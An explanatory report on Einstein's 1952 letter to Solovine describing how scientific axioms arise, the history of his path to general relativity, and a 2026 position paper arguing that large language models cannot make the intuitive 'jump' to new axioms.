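# Einstein's scheme of discovery in his 1952 letter to Solovine and its use in Tom Zahavy's "LLMs can't jump"

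## The letter, the paper and the terms needed to follow them

Every physical theory rests on a few assumptions that nobody has derived from anything more basic. In Newton's mechanics, one such assumption is that a body left to itself keeps moving in a straight line. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity rests on the assumption that light in a vacuum has the same speed for every observer in uniform motion. A physicist can calculate what follows from such assumptions and check the results, but it is harder to say where the assumptions come from. A private letter by Einstein and a paper on artificial intelligence (AI), written almost seventy-four years apart, both concern that question.

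Einstein's letter to Maurice Solovine, a friend of fifty years, is dated 7 May 1952 and appears in English in Einstein's *Letters to Solovine*. In it, Einstein takes immediate sense experiences (E) as the data of science. He holds that the connection from these experiences to the axioms of a theory (A) is intuitive, not logical. Particular statements (S) follow logically from the axioms, and scientists then compare these statements with experience.

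In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies this scheme to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. He calls the step from experiences to axioms the jump (J) and argues that these models cannot make it. He grants that they already generalise well from data and are fast getting better at drawing conclusions from given premises, but he says they have no mechanism for arriving at new premises. His test case is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein finished in 1915.

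The preprint dates from 27 January 2026. Google DeepMind presented it in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The conference lists it as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment, and this one reports none. Zahavy's evidence is the history of physics, for which he relies on other people's scholarship, and he says he does not claim to be a physicist. His own field is reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. He also knows the deductive side of the subject from his work on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems.

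### Solovine and the Olympia Academy

During the Easter holidays of 1902, Solovine, a Romanian student in Bern, read a newspaper advertisement in which Einstein offered physics lessons at three francs an hour. Solovine had arrived without settling on a subject. He was strongly drawn to philosophy but also wanted to learn about concrete things, so he took mathematics, physics and geology as well. His physics professor liked to disparage theories as more or less arbitrary constructions that new facts would eventually overturn, while carefully measured facts would last. Solovine found the theories more absorbing than the facts, but he lacked the mathematics to follow them.

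The lessons never really began, because at the third meeting Einstein told Solovine that he did not need a tutor and that their conversations were more interesting. Solovine then proposed that they read and discuss a major work together. Within weeks Conrad Habicht, whom Einstein knew from Schaffhausen, joined them, and the three called their evenings the Olympia Academy, as a joke on grander institutions. They read a page, half a page or a single sentence at a time, and could argue about an important problem for several days.

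Their reading list, which Solovine recorded in his introduction to the letters, ranged from Spinoza's *Ethics* to Riemann on the foundations of geometry. Four of the writers on it discussed where general principles come from. The group spent weeks on David Hume's criticism of causality. Hume had pointed out that we see one event follow another but never see that it must, so we expect the same sequence tomorrow out of habit, not because we have proof. They also spent a long time on Book III of John Stuart Mill's *Logic*, in which Mill treats induction as the means by which science establishes its general laws and sets out methods for doing it well.

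Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, supplied a method for criticizing concepts such as absolute space by tracing them back to the experiences that gave rise to them and distrusting whatever those experiences do not support. Henri Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* held the three friends "spellbound" for weeks, as Solovine put it. Poincaré thought convention played a large part in science. He argued that experiment cannot refute the principles of mechanics because they function as definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science*. On that view, scientists partly choose their principles, which neither Hume nor Mill had quite said.

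The Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 2* credits these readings with directing Einstein's attention to how scientific concepts form, to the role of conventions, and to the place of formal principles in a theory. A well-documented example of this influence concerns simultaneity. Before 1905, physicists assumed, without knowing it, that whether two distant events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer. Einstein later called this an axiom and said it had sat "unrecognized in the unconscious".

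Einstein's way of removing the axiom of absolute simultaneity shows what he had taken from Hume and Mach. *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity* (Norton, 2004) reconstructs his reasoning. Nobody directly experiences the simultaneity of distant events, so Einstein supplied a definition. Suppose an observer stands at the midpoint of a platform with a clock at each end. If light signals from the two clocks reach the observer together, they left at the same time. A second observer moves along the platform at a steady speed. For this observer, the midpoint moves away from one signal and towards the other, so the signals travel unequal distances to reach it. Light has the same speed for both observers, so the second observer concludes that the signal with the longer journey left earlier. The two observers apply the same definition but disagree about whether the signals left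 at the same time, so simultaneity is not absolute.

Hume and Mach had not done this analysis. On Norton's reading, Einstein took from them a general rule that a concept can represent something real only so far as experience supports it. He then went further than either, keeping the concept of distant simultaneity and choosing a new definition for it, whereas a follower of Mach would have thrown the concept out as idle metaphysics. The choice was free within limits, because the definition works only if light behaves in certain ways. In a letter of December 1915 to the philosopher Moritz Schlick, Einstein ranked Hume's influence on this work well above Mach's. Norton speculates that Einstein thought Mach left too little room for inventing concepts. That would fit Einstein's later remark that Mach's approach "can only stamp out harmful vermin" and gives birth to nothing living.

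Einstein read and argued a great deal in the nearly half century between these evenings and the letter of 1952, so it would be a mistake to treat the letter as their direct product. But the Academy does explain why he could be so brief. He and Solovine first discussed induction, causality and convention there, so Solovine could follow a scheme of a few lines where a stranger would have needed an essay.

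The meetings ended when Habicht and then Solovine left Bern. Solovine dates his departure to November 1906, though Einstein's letter of 3 May that year already addresses him as living elsewhere. Einstein and Solovine wrote to each other until February 1955, two months before Einstein's death. In the later years, much of their correspondence concerns Solovine's French translations of Einstein's books, with queries about single words and awkward passages. In August 1953 Einstein called Solovine his only faithful translator and "my only truly observant reader". Einstein drew up the scheme in a similar exchange, because Solovine had misunderstood him on a point of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Einstein partly blamed his own wording.

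### Axioms, deduction and induction

An axiom is an assumption that a chain of reasoning starts from and does not prove. When three friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill equally, that agreement is their axiom. They could have agreed on something else, and no calculation would have proved them wrong.

Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If a bill comes to 90 francs and three diners owe equal shares, each owes 30, and no further evidence could change that while the premises hold. But deduction doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. If one of the diners was a guest of the other two, the premise of equal shares is false, and the answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

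In physics, an axiom is kept only as long as the statements deduced from it agree with observation. It need not seem obvious. One of the axioms at issue in Zahavy's paper is the equivalence principle, the assumption that, locally, uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field have the same effects. Other writers would call such an assumption a principle or a postulate, and this report treats the three words as interchangeable.

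Induction is inference from observed cases to a general rule. In the textbook example, someone who has seen a thousand white swans concludes that all swans are white. The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, uses the same example. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it can be false, and in this case it is, because Australia has black swans. Simple induction like this also keeps to the terms of the observations, so facts about swans and colours lead only to a rule about swans and colours. Zahavy's argument depends partly on whether more powerful kinds of learning from data have the same limit, because he counts training AI systems on large bodies of data as induction.

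A further form of inference, abduction, goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone who finds the street wet under a clear sky supposes that a cleaning lorry has just passed. Zahavy takes the three-way division from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and places the jump under abduction. A later paper, *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), defines the jump as the abductive move from evidence to a new system of axioms. This is much narrower than abduction in general, since the person in the example can explain the wet street without changing any basic assumption about water or streets.

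### Language models and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it mainly to predict text. They split an enormous collection of writing into short pieces called tokens. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program adjusts the values slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Training on the whole collection in this way produces a network that can continue almost any text plausibly.

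The difference between a prediction and the outcome is an error signal, which a learning system can try to reduce. Much of Zahavy's argument depends on his claim that Einstein had no such signal.

After training an LLM to predict text, developers usually train it further on problems with answers that a program can check, rewarding successful attempts. They also train it to write out intermediate reasoning and to use tools such as search engines and programming languages. The familiar description of an LLM as a machine that predicts the next word is therefore accurate about the first stage of training and about how the output appears, token by token, but we can infer very little from it alone about what the finished system can do.

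A world model is a learned simulator that takes a description or image of an environment and predicts how that environment will change. People do something similar when they reach for where a falling glass is about to be. Some world models only continue a scene, and Zahavy puts video generators such as Google's Veo in this group. Others, such as DeepMind's Genie, also take actions as input, so a user or another program can intervene in the scene and change what happens next. Zahavy hopes that successors to this second kind will make machine discovery possible. He also uses "world model" more loosely, for whatever picture of the underlying laws a network has learned from its data. A "flawed world model" in that sense may not involve video or simulated environments.

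*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats language models as a special case of world models and describes a continuous path from one to the other. The two are usually contrasted, with LLMs said to predict tokens and world models to simulate reality. If Dubois is right, the question for Zahavy is what a simulator must include before it can support a jump, and whether it is called an LLM or a world model matters less.

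By late 2026 LLMs also work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps by choosing actions, running programs and using the results to decide what to do next. They prove major theorems too. In September an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Sceptics about scientific discovery by LLMs mostly do not deny these abilities. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written within days of OpenAI's announcement, the sociologist of science Harry Collins allows that a computer working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can find things that no human could. His objection concerns an earlier stage of science, when scientists have yet to agree on what counts as data. Zahavy concedes even more, since he thinks a modern LLM could plausibly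 derive general relativity if someone supplied it with Einstein's physical assumptions.

The dispute is therefore about one step of science, the jump, and competence in the other steps does not settle it. The boundary of that step is less clear than the scheme makes it look. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement in the age of AI, describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate, because AI systems such as Co-Scientist have generated research hypotheses, and laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from some of them. This is good evidence of abduction in the everyday sense but weaker evidence about the jump, because a hypothesis can be new and correct without changing any axiom of its field.

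*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends Zahavy's question of where new rules come from to mathematics, where there are no physical phenomena, such as falling bodies, to suggest an answer. Zahavy restricts his proposal about world models to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs the jump as much as physics does, but grants that a mathematician's starting "experience" would have to be of another kind, drawn from abstract formal systems.

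## 1907 to 1915: how Einstein reached general relativity

Zahavy's test case starts from the fact that a hammer and a feather dropped together in a vacuum land together. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity gives no reason for this, though the match was exact as far as anyone could measure. In 1907 Einstein decided that it could not be a coincidence. His work on the problem ended in November 1915, with equations very close to ones he had rejected almost three years earlier.

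### Two meanings of mass

In Newton's theory every body attracts every other, with a force that grows with their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Mass enters the theory in two ways. Inertial mass, m_i, measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, so a force F produces an acceleration a according to F = m_i a. Gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on the body, so near the Earth's surface F = m_g g, where g is the strength of the field. For a falling body the two expressions describe the same force:

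m_i a = m_g g, and therefore a = (m_g / m_i) g.

If the two masses are equal for every body, the fraction is 1 and everything falls with the acceleration g. If gold had a gravitational mass one per cent greater than its inertial mass, it would fall with an acceleration one per cent greater than g. Newton's laws don't rule this out. In *Ideas and Methods*, a manuscript from about 1920 published in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein describes the two masses as constants "which by definition are completely independent of each other". Electric charge is in fact independent of inertia, so two bodies of the same inertial mass can carry different charges and therefore accelerate differently in the same electric field.

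Only experiment could show whether the two masses agree. Newton tested this with pendulums. Gravity drives a pendulum's swing and inertia resists it, so pendulums of equal length with bobs of different materials swing at the same rate only if the ratio of the masses is the same in all of them. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later hung a rod from a thin wire, with weights of different materials at its ends. The Earth's gravity acts on each weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, and the slight outward push from the Earth's rotation acts in proportion to its inertial mass. A difference in the ratio between the two materials would therefore have twisted the wire. Zahavy puts the accuracy of Newton's test at one part in a thousand and that of Eötvös's at one in a billion.

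Einstein did not need that precision, because Galileo's observation that all bodies fall alike was enough for him. He later recalled that he had been sure of the equality before he knew of Eötvös's experiments, according to the editors' note *Theory of Relativity* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein.

### Why gravity did not fit special relativity

Newton's attraction is also instantaneous, so if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at the same moment. But Einstein had given up absolute simultaneity in 1905, and in special relativity there is no single "same moment" for the Sun and the Earth. He had to face the conflict in 1907, while he was still a clerk in the Bern patent office, because Johannes Stark commissioned a review article on relativity from him. Norton writes in *Einstein for Everyone* that Einstein checked the branches of physics against his theory one by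 one and met little trouble until he came to gravity.

The obvious repair was to make gravity travel at the speed of light. A change in the Sun would then affect the Earth only after about eight and a third minutes, and the theory would no longer need a shared "now". Physicists could do this in many ways, all with predictions very close to Newton's. Poincaré and the mathematician Hermann Minkowski, who first treated space and time as one four-dimensional spacetime, saw no great difficulty beyond choosing among them.

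Einstein objected that in theories of gravity modified to fit special relativity, a body moving sideways falls slightly less far in a given time than one dropped from rest. No experiment of the day could have detected the difference, and others who knew of it thought it too small to matter. Norton can only guess why it bothered Einstein so much, and suggests that he may have pictured a hot body, whose atoms move faster, falling differently from a cold one. Einstein treated Galileo's rule that all bodies fall alike as exactly true, while his colleagues accepted it as an approximation, and he concluded that no adequate theory of gravity would fit inside special relativity.

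### The falling observer and the accelerated box

Einstein saw a way out while he was writing the review. *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence* (Norton, 1985) dates the idea to October or November 1907. In his *Kyoto Lecture* fifteen years later, published in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he recalled sitting in a chair in the patent office when it suddenly struck him that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight.

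If a man falls from a roof and lets go of his tools on the way down, he and the tools fall with the same acceleration, so the tools stay at rest or in steady motion relative to him. Apart from the air and the approaching ground, nothing near him shows that he is falling. A single object that fell differently would reveal it, but there is no such object. In *Ideas and Methods* Einstein concludes that the man may rightly regard himself as at rest, with no gravitational field in his immediate surroundings, so whether a field exists there depends on the observer.

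Einstein then considered the reverse case. A physicist wakes in a closed box, far from any star or planet, while something outside pulls the box with constant acceleration. The physicist lets go of a lead ball and a wooden one. Seen from outside, no force acts on the balls, which keep moving at the speed they had when released until the floor catches up with them. Seen from inside, both balls fall to the floor with the same acceleration despite their different materials, which is the distinguishing feature of gravity. Classical mechanics allows only the first description, but Einstein also allowed the physicist to say that the box is at rest in a gravitational field.

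In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein uses a variation of this thought experiment to link gravitational and inertial mass. The man in the box hangs a weight from the ceiling on a rope. He says gravity pulls the weight down, so the tension in the rope depends on the weight's gravitational mass. An observer outside says the rope pulls the weight along with the accelerating box, so the tension depends on its inertial mass. Both are describing the same tension, so if both descriptions are legitimate, the two masses must be equal. Einstein's theory therefore requires an equality that was a coincidence in Newton's.

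In the 1907 article, according to the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein postulated that a uniform gravitational field has exactly the same physical effects as a matching acceleration of the observer's surroundings. This is the equivalence principle. Physicists already knew that balls drop alike in the two cases, but nobody had tested Einstein's claim that light, clocks, magnets and every other physical process behave alike too. Because the principle covered every process, he could use special relativity alone to work out what happens in an accelerating box, then apply the result to gravity. If a flash of light crosses the box while the box accelerates upwards, the flash meets the far wall lower down than it would if the box were moving steadily. A physicist inside sees the light bend downwards, so gravity must bend light. By the same reasoning, Einstein concluded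 that clocks run slower deeper in a gravitational field.

The equivalence principle concerns a uniform gravitational field, and the Earth's is not uniform. In a wide enough box falling towards the Earth, two balls released side by side drift together, because each falls towards the Earth's centre. Norton objects to the claim, often made in textbooks, that free fall removes gravity within a small region, because in the finished theory free fall does not remove the curvature of spacetime. He notes that Einstein himself stuck to the version with the accelerated box. Einstein also hoped that the principle would lead to a theory in which all motion is relative, including accelerated motion. Norton reports a growing consensus that general relativity does not achieve this in any interesting sense. In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, he calls the equivalence principle and Einstein's other famous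 principles a dubious logical foundation for the final theory, however much they helped Einstein find it.

### From one special field to geometry

The accelerated box gave Einstein one kind of gravitational field that he understood completely, and he spent five years trying to generalise from it. By 1912 he had a theory of static fields, which do not change with time. Newton's theory describes a field by its potential, a number at each point whose change from place to place gives the force. In Einstein's static theory, the speed of light varied from place to place and served as the potential. Critics pointed out that he had built his fame on a constant speed of light. More seriously, the first version of the theory violated the conservation of energy and momentum, and he had to modify it. Norton judges that the 1912 theory was in tension with the equivalence principle and that its successor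 of 1913 flatly contradicted it.

Another thought experiment led him to geometry. Someone measures a stationary disc, ten feet across, with one-foot rulers. Ten rulers span the diameter and about thirty-one go round the rim, as Euclid's geometry requires. A second disc of the same diameter spins fast, carrying its rulers with it. By special relativity, a moving ruler is shorter along its direction of motion. The rulers on the rim lie along that direction and shrink, while those on the diameter lie across it and do not. More than thirty-one rulers therefore fit round the rim, and the circumference is no longer π times the diameter. Rotation is a kind of acceleration, and Einstein had tied acceleration to gravity, so he expected gravity to disturb Euclid's geometry as well.

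In Kyoto, Einstein compared stating a physical law without geometry to expressing a thought without language. He said that in 1912 he "suddenly realized" that the key might lie in Carl Friedrich Gauss's theory of curved surfaces, which he remembered from a course he took as a student.

The central object in that kind of geometry is the metric, a set of numbers that converts differences in coordinates into distances. On the Earth, one degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator and about 56 kilometres at sixty degrees north, so a navigator needs the conversion at each latitude. In four-dimensional spacetime the conversion takes sixteen numbers at every point, ten of them independent. Einstein proposed that these numbers are the gravitational field, which gave him ten potentials in place of Newton's one.

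### The Zurich Notebook

Einstein moved to Zurich in the summer of 1912 and asked Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate who was a mathematician there, for help. Grossmann found the mathematics they needed in a 1901 review article by the Italian mathematicians Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita on tensors, which are arrays of numbers that change by fixed rules when the coordinates change. An equation between tensors that holds in one coordinate system holds in all of them, and physicists call such an equation generally covariant.

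Einstein wanted generally covariant equations because he thought they would make all states of motion equivalent. In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) use maps to explain why this was a mistake. The shortest route between two cities may look curved on one map and straight on another, but it is still the shortest route whichever map is used. In the same way, rewriting a law in new coordinates does not make an accelerated path through spacetime equivalent to an unaccelerated one.

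What Einstein still lacked was the law by which matter determines the metric. Newton's theory offered a pattern for it in Poisson's equation,

∇²φ = 4πGρ,

where φ is the potential, ρ the density of matter and G the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The left side describes how the potential varies around a point, and the right side gives the amount of matter there. Einstein wanted ten equations of the same general form. They had to reproduce Newton's results for weak, static fields such as the Sun's, and they had to respect the conservation of energy and momentum. He also wanted them to hold for rotating observers, so that he could treat the outward force on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity.

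His private calculations from these months survive in the Zurich Notebook. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, distinguish two strategies in it. In the mathematical strategy, Einstein started from a tensor with the right behaviour under changes of coordinates and then checked whether it made physical sense. In the physical strategy, he started from Newton's law, the conservation laws and an analogy with electromagnetism, and considered changes of coordinates afterwards.

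Einstein tried the mathematical strategy first. The natural starting point was the Riemann tensor, which contains all the information about the curvature of spacetime, and the Ricci tensor, which is derived from it and has fewer components. On one page, under the heading "Grossmann", he wrote out the Ricci tensor, split it into two parts and labelled the second "probable gravitation tensor". He gave up the equations based on that second part in the winter of 1912–13, but published them on 4 November 1915.

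### Why Einstein dropped the nearly correct equations

In his half of the paper he published with Einstein in 1913, Grossmann briefly reports that the Ricci tensor does not reduce to Newton's expression when the field is weak and static. Zahavy calls this the "fatal error". In his account, the geometry was right but an assumption about static fields was wrong, and it took two exhausting years to find that out.

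Einstein assumed that space around the Sun is perfectly flat, so that only one of the ten numbers in the metric varies from place to place. In the final theory, that space is slightly curved. Norton (2005), in *A Conjecture on Einstein, the Independent Reality of Spacetime Coordinate Systems*, traces this misleading assumption partly to the accelerated box, the thought experiment that started Einstein's search. Space inside the box is flat, and Einstein generalised from the field there, the one he knew well, to all static fields.

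This cannot be the whole explanation. The "probable gravitation tensor" in the notebook reduces to Newton's law while leaving space around the Sun flat. Einstein could have kept the equations based on it without giving up his wrong assumption, but he dropped them too. Norton points out that Einstein had still not noticed that the assumption was wrong when he revived these equations on 4 November 1915. Correcting it therefore cannot be why he returned to them, and Norton concludes that there was a second error.

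Norton, Janssen and Renn studied the notebook in the same research group, founded in Berlin in 1991, and they still disagree about what that second error was, though it concerns coordinates. Newton's law in its usual form holds only in certain coordinate systems. To compare a covariant equation with it, a physicist today picks coordinates in which some terms vanish and drops those terms, but still treats the full equation as the law. Janssen and Renn argue that Einstein took the shortened equation as the law. He also expected the same choice of coordinates to secure the conservation of energy and momentum. But the shortened equation fails for a rotating observer in empty space, and Einstein insisted on including that case.

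Norton finds it implausible that Einstein had overlooked the modern procedure. He conjectures that Einstein thought coordinate systems existed independently of the fields they describe. The special coordinates in which Newton's law reappears would then have marked certain states of motion as privileged, and Einstein was trying to get rid of privileged motions. The evidence does not settle the matter, and Janssen and Renn say their account of 1915 is compatible with either view. They also doubt that the flat-space assumption played the role Norton gives it in Einstein's rejection of the Ricci tensor, though they agree that it kept him from adding a term the final equations need.

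Zahavy's version is therefore too simple. In the account he relies on, *Einstein for Everyone*, Norton names two causes and says that historians still debate them. The difference matters because Zahavy suggests that current AI systems could find a mistake like Einstein's by trying different subsets of the axioms. That might well expose the assumption of flat space, which Einstein had stated openly. A habit in how he handled coordinates is harder to catch that way, because nobody had listed it as an assumption.

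### The "Entwurf" theory and its collapse

Einstein now switched to the physical strategy and built equations to meet his physical requirements directly. He and Grossmann published them in June 1913 in a paper historians call the *Entwurf* (German for "outline" or "draft"), after the first word of its title. The theory already had nearly all the mathematical tools of general relativity, but its ten field equations were complicated, had no clear geometric meaning and were known to keep their form only under a narrow class of coordinate changes.

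Later that year, his "hole argument" persuaded him that the generally covariant equations he had failed to find were not worth having. He imagined a region of spacetime without matter, the hole. If the equations are generally covariant, the same matter outside the hole is compatible with two metrics inside it that look different, so the equations seem unable to determine what happens there. He later concluded that his mistake was to treat the points in the hole as if their coordinates gave them an identity of their own.

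The Entwurf theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half as much as general relativity predicts, so an early test could have shown it was wrong. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to the Crimea to photograph starlight passing the Sun during the eclipse of August 1914. But war broke out, the Russians interned him as an enemy national and confiscated his equipment, and nobody took the measurement.

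In October 1914, Einstein, now in Berlin, completed an article that derived the theory from a Lagrangian, a single expression from which the ten field equations follow by a standard procedure. He believed he had proved that only the Lagrangian that gives the Entwurf equations would work. In September 1915 he discovered that the equations fail for rotation, a problem his friend Michele Besso had pointed out two years earlier. In October he found that his proof of uniqueness did not hold. He also knew that the theory gave the wrong motion for Mercury.

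### Four papers in November 1915

Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper on each of four consecutive Thursdays. In the first, on 4 November, he went back to the "probable gravitation tensor" of the notebook. A week later he made the equations generally covariant, at the price of a speculative hypothesis that all matter consists of electromagnetic fields. On 18 November he accounted for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. On 25 November he added one term to the equations, found that he no longer needed the hypothesis about matter, and had the final theory. In a common modern form, which Zahavy also uses, the field equations are

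R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik.

The left side describes the geometry of spacetime. R_ik is the Ricci tensor, g_ik is the metric, and R is a single number that summarises the curvature at each point. The right side describes matter. T_ik, the stress-energy tensor, gives the energy, momentum, pressure and stress at each point. The constant κ is proportional to Newton's G and sets how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. The labels i and k each run over the four dimensions of spacetime, so the line contains ten different equations. A planet or a dropped stone then follows the straightest path through the curved spacetime, with no force pulling it off course.

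The equations allow spacetime to be curved even where there is no matter. Outside the Sun, the right side is zero and so is the Ricci tensor, but the Riemann tensor is not, and this remaining curvature keeps the planets in their orbits. The equations are also non-linear, so the effects of two masses do not simply add up, which physicists describe by saying that gravity is itself a source of gravity.

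Einstein hurried partly because David Hilbert, the leading mathematician in Göttingen, was working on the same problem. Hilbert presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's final paper. The page proofs of Hilbert's article surfaced in the 1990s. Janssen and Renn report that the theory in them is not yet generally covariant and in important ways resembles the Entwurf theory more than the finished theory.

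### A sudden insight or a long reorganisation

Einstein's recollections favour sudden insight, as in his Kyoto lecture, where he described being startled by a thought while sitting in a chair in the patent office. But he described the last stage differently, maintaining in old age that he could have found the gravitational equations only through mathematics, using the formal principle of general covariance. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as history, and think they served to justify his mathematical approach to the unified field theory he was then seeking.

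Historians disagree most about what happened in October 1915. On the standard account, for which Janssen and Renn cite Norton as the fullest source, Einstein abandoned the physical strategy and returned to the mathematics he had dropped too early. Janssen and Renn believe that he kept his Lagrangian method of 1914 and changed one component. He had always defined the gravitational field by the simplest expression for how the metric changes from point to point. He replaced this with the Christoffel symbols, combinations of three such expressions that the mathematics of curved spaces suggests. In the first November paper he called his old definition "a fateful prejudice", and later that month he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the new one had been the key to the solution. With that change, the old method yields the notebook equations and ensures that energy and momentum are conserved.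 Janssen and Renn compare the Entwurf theory to a scaffold and the final theory to the arch Einstein built on it.

They admit that no conclusive evidence shows whether the new definition or the return to the Riemann tensor came first. In Mathematical Reviews (2023), a reviewer of their 2022 book disagreed with their emphasis, holding that Einstein found the equations by discovering general covariance and regretting that the book's title did not say so.

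Janssen and Renn argue, persuasively on this point at least, that Einstein's two years on the Entwurf theory were more than a search for a mistake. The Lagrangian method he developed in those years solved the conservation problem that had contributed to his failure in Zurich.

Renn (2004), in *The Relativity Revolution from the Perspective of Historical Epistemology*, applies the idea of slow reorganisation to the whole story. He compares a scientific revolution to a slow geological process, with Einstein as the man who happened to be on the volcano when it erupted. Renn traces even the accelerated box to Mach, who had asked whether the water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides because it rotates relative to the distant stars, and had compared the spinning bucket with a bucket at rest and the stars revolving around it. Renn regards this as the blueprint for Einstein's comparison of an accelerated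 system with one at rest in a gravitational field. On his account, Einstein's trouble in Zurich was that he had too much relevant knowledge. Newton's theory, electromagnetism, the conservation laws and the equivalence principle all constrained the answer, and he had to work through one candidate after another, alternating between the two strategies, to find out whether they were compatible.

These readings conflict less over 1907 than they seem to, because an idea can come suddenly and still be built from older ones, and Einstein told his Kyoto audience that he had needed eight more years to complete the theory. The readings differ much more in what they imply about the jump.

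Zahavy treats the sudden insight in the patent office in 1907 as the jump, and most of what followed as working out its consequences. But that insight did not supply all the axioms. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein had assembled by 1913, and the box bears directly on only two of them, the equivalence principle and the extension of relativity to accelerated motion. Two others carry over the form and the results of Newton's theory, and the stress-energy tensor came from the physicist Max Laue. The idea that the metric is the gravitational field dates from 1912 and does not follow logically from the equivalence principle. Einstein said it began with another sudden realisation, so an account based on sudden insights needs at least two jumps.

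On Renn's reading, it is hard to count jumps because Einstein revised his basic assumptions in response to what he had deduced from them, so choosing axioms and drawing conclusions were not separate stages. This makes the achievement less mysterious, since most of the ingredients were available to any well-read physicist of the time. It also means that some of the work from 1913 to 1915 that Zahavy assigns to deduction included changes to the axioms. The equations in the notebook are the same as those of 4 November 1915, but Einstein had changed his understanding of the coordinates in them and of which quantity represents the gravitational field.

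## 1918 to 1952: Einstein's account of how theories arise, and the letter to Solovine

Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915. Within three years he was explaining in public how such theories arise, and he returned to the subject for the rest of his life. He had already published nearly everything in the scheme he drew for Solovine in 1952, though seldom so briefly.

### Earlier statements, 1918 to 1949

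In 1918 Einstein spoke about the principles of research at a celebration of Max Planck's sixtieth birthday. He said that a physicist's highest task is to find the most general laws, from which he can then deduce a picture of the world. In Einstein's view, no logical path leads to those laws, and physicists can reach them only by intuition, supported by a feeling for experience. He accepted that in principle there should therefore be many equally well supported systems of physics, but he thought that in practice one system had always turned out to be clearly better than its rivals at any given time.

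In December 1919 a Berlin newspaper printed a short article by Einstein on induction and deduction in physics, in which he argued against the textbook picture of scientists collecting single facts and generalising from them step by step. Hägele (2004), in *Einsteins Leitideen als Triebfeder und Begrenzung seiner Theorienbildung*, quotes his main objection, that a researcher without preconceived opinions could not pick out the facts simple enough to reveal a law from an enormous mass of complicated experience. For example, someone who wrote down everything that fell in a garden during one autumn would have many pages on fluttering leaves and a few on apples and hailstones. Only a reader who had already decided to ignore the effect of the air would find Galileo's rule that all bodies fall with the same acceleration in those pages.

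Hägele connects this with the historian Gerald Holton, who used the word "themata" for basic assumptions and judgements that scientists derive neither from observed facts nor from logic. Such intuitions may lead to a law, but they can also delay its discovery. For nearly two thousand years, from Plato to Copernicus, astronomers assumed that heavenly bodies move in circles. Ptolemy's reason was that only uniform circular motion suits divine beings.

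Einstein also argued in the article that no amount of success proves a theory's principles, because other principles might fit all the available evidence equally well. For this reason the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 7* classes his principles as conventions in Poincaré's sense, which the evidence restricts but does not determine. In his Princeton lectures of 1921, Einstein compared concepts to clothes, whose cut depends on the shape of the human body but cannot be deduced from it.

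Mathematics looked like an exception because its results are certain. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture from the same year, Einstein explained that people who agree on the axioms and the rules of deduction will agree on the conclusions. Other scientists would have no reason to envy this certainty if the conclusions concerned only imaginary objects. The difficulty starts when a straight line represents something real, such as a ray of light. Suppose a surveyor measures a very large triangle with light rays and finds that its angles do not add up to 180 degrees. The surveyor can conclude that space is not Euclidean, or keep Euclidean geometry and conclude that the light did not travel straight.

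According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein thought it useful for the time being to test geometry separately, with rulers and clocks, but held that, strictly speaking, only geometry and physics together can be true or false. He owed this view largely to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem argued that an experiment tests a whole body of assumptions at once, including those about the instruments, so a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong.

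Einstein was already using the idea in notes for a course he taught in Zurich in 1910–11. Physicists define electric charge by the force that small charged bodies exert on one another, but nobody can put such a body inside a solid to measure the charge at a point within it. A strict follower of Mach would have said it was meaningless to talk about that charge. Einstein kept the concept because the theory as a whole could still agree or disagree with the experiments as a whole.

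By 1936, in the essay *Physics and Reality*, he was also applying the argument to ordinary words. He called science a refinement of everyday thinking and described how people arrive at the idea of a solid object. Certain sights and feelings of touch keep occurring together. A person assigns them a concept, such as "table", and then treats the table as existing whether or not anyone is looking at it. Neither step is logically necessary. Einstein said that a concept is related to experience as a cloakroom ticket is to an overcoat, not as soup is to beef. Nobody could extract the ticket's number from the coat the way a cook extracts soup from beef.

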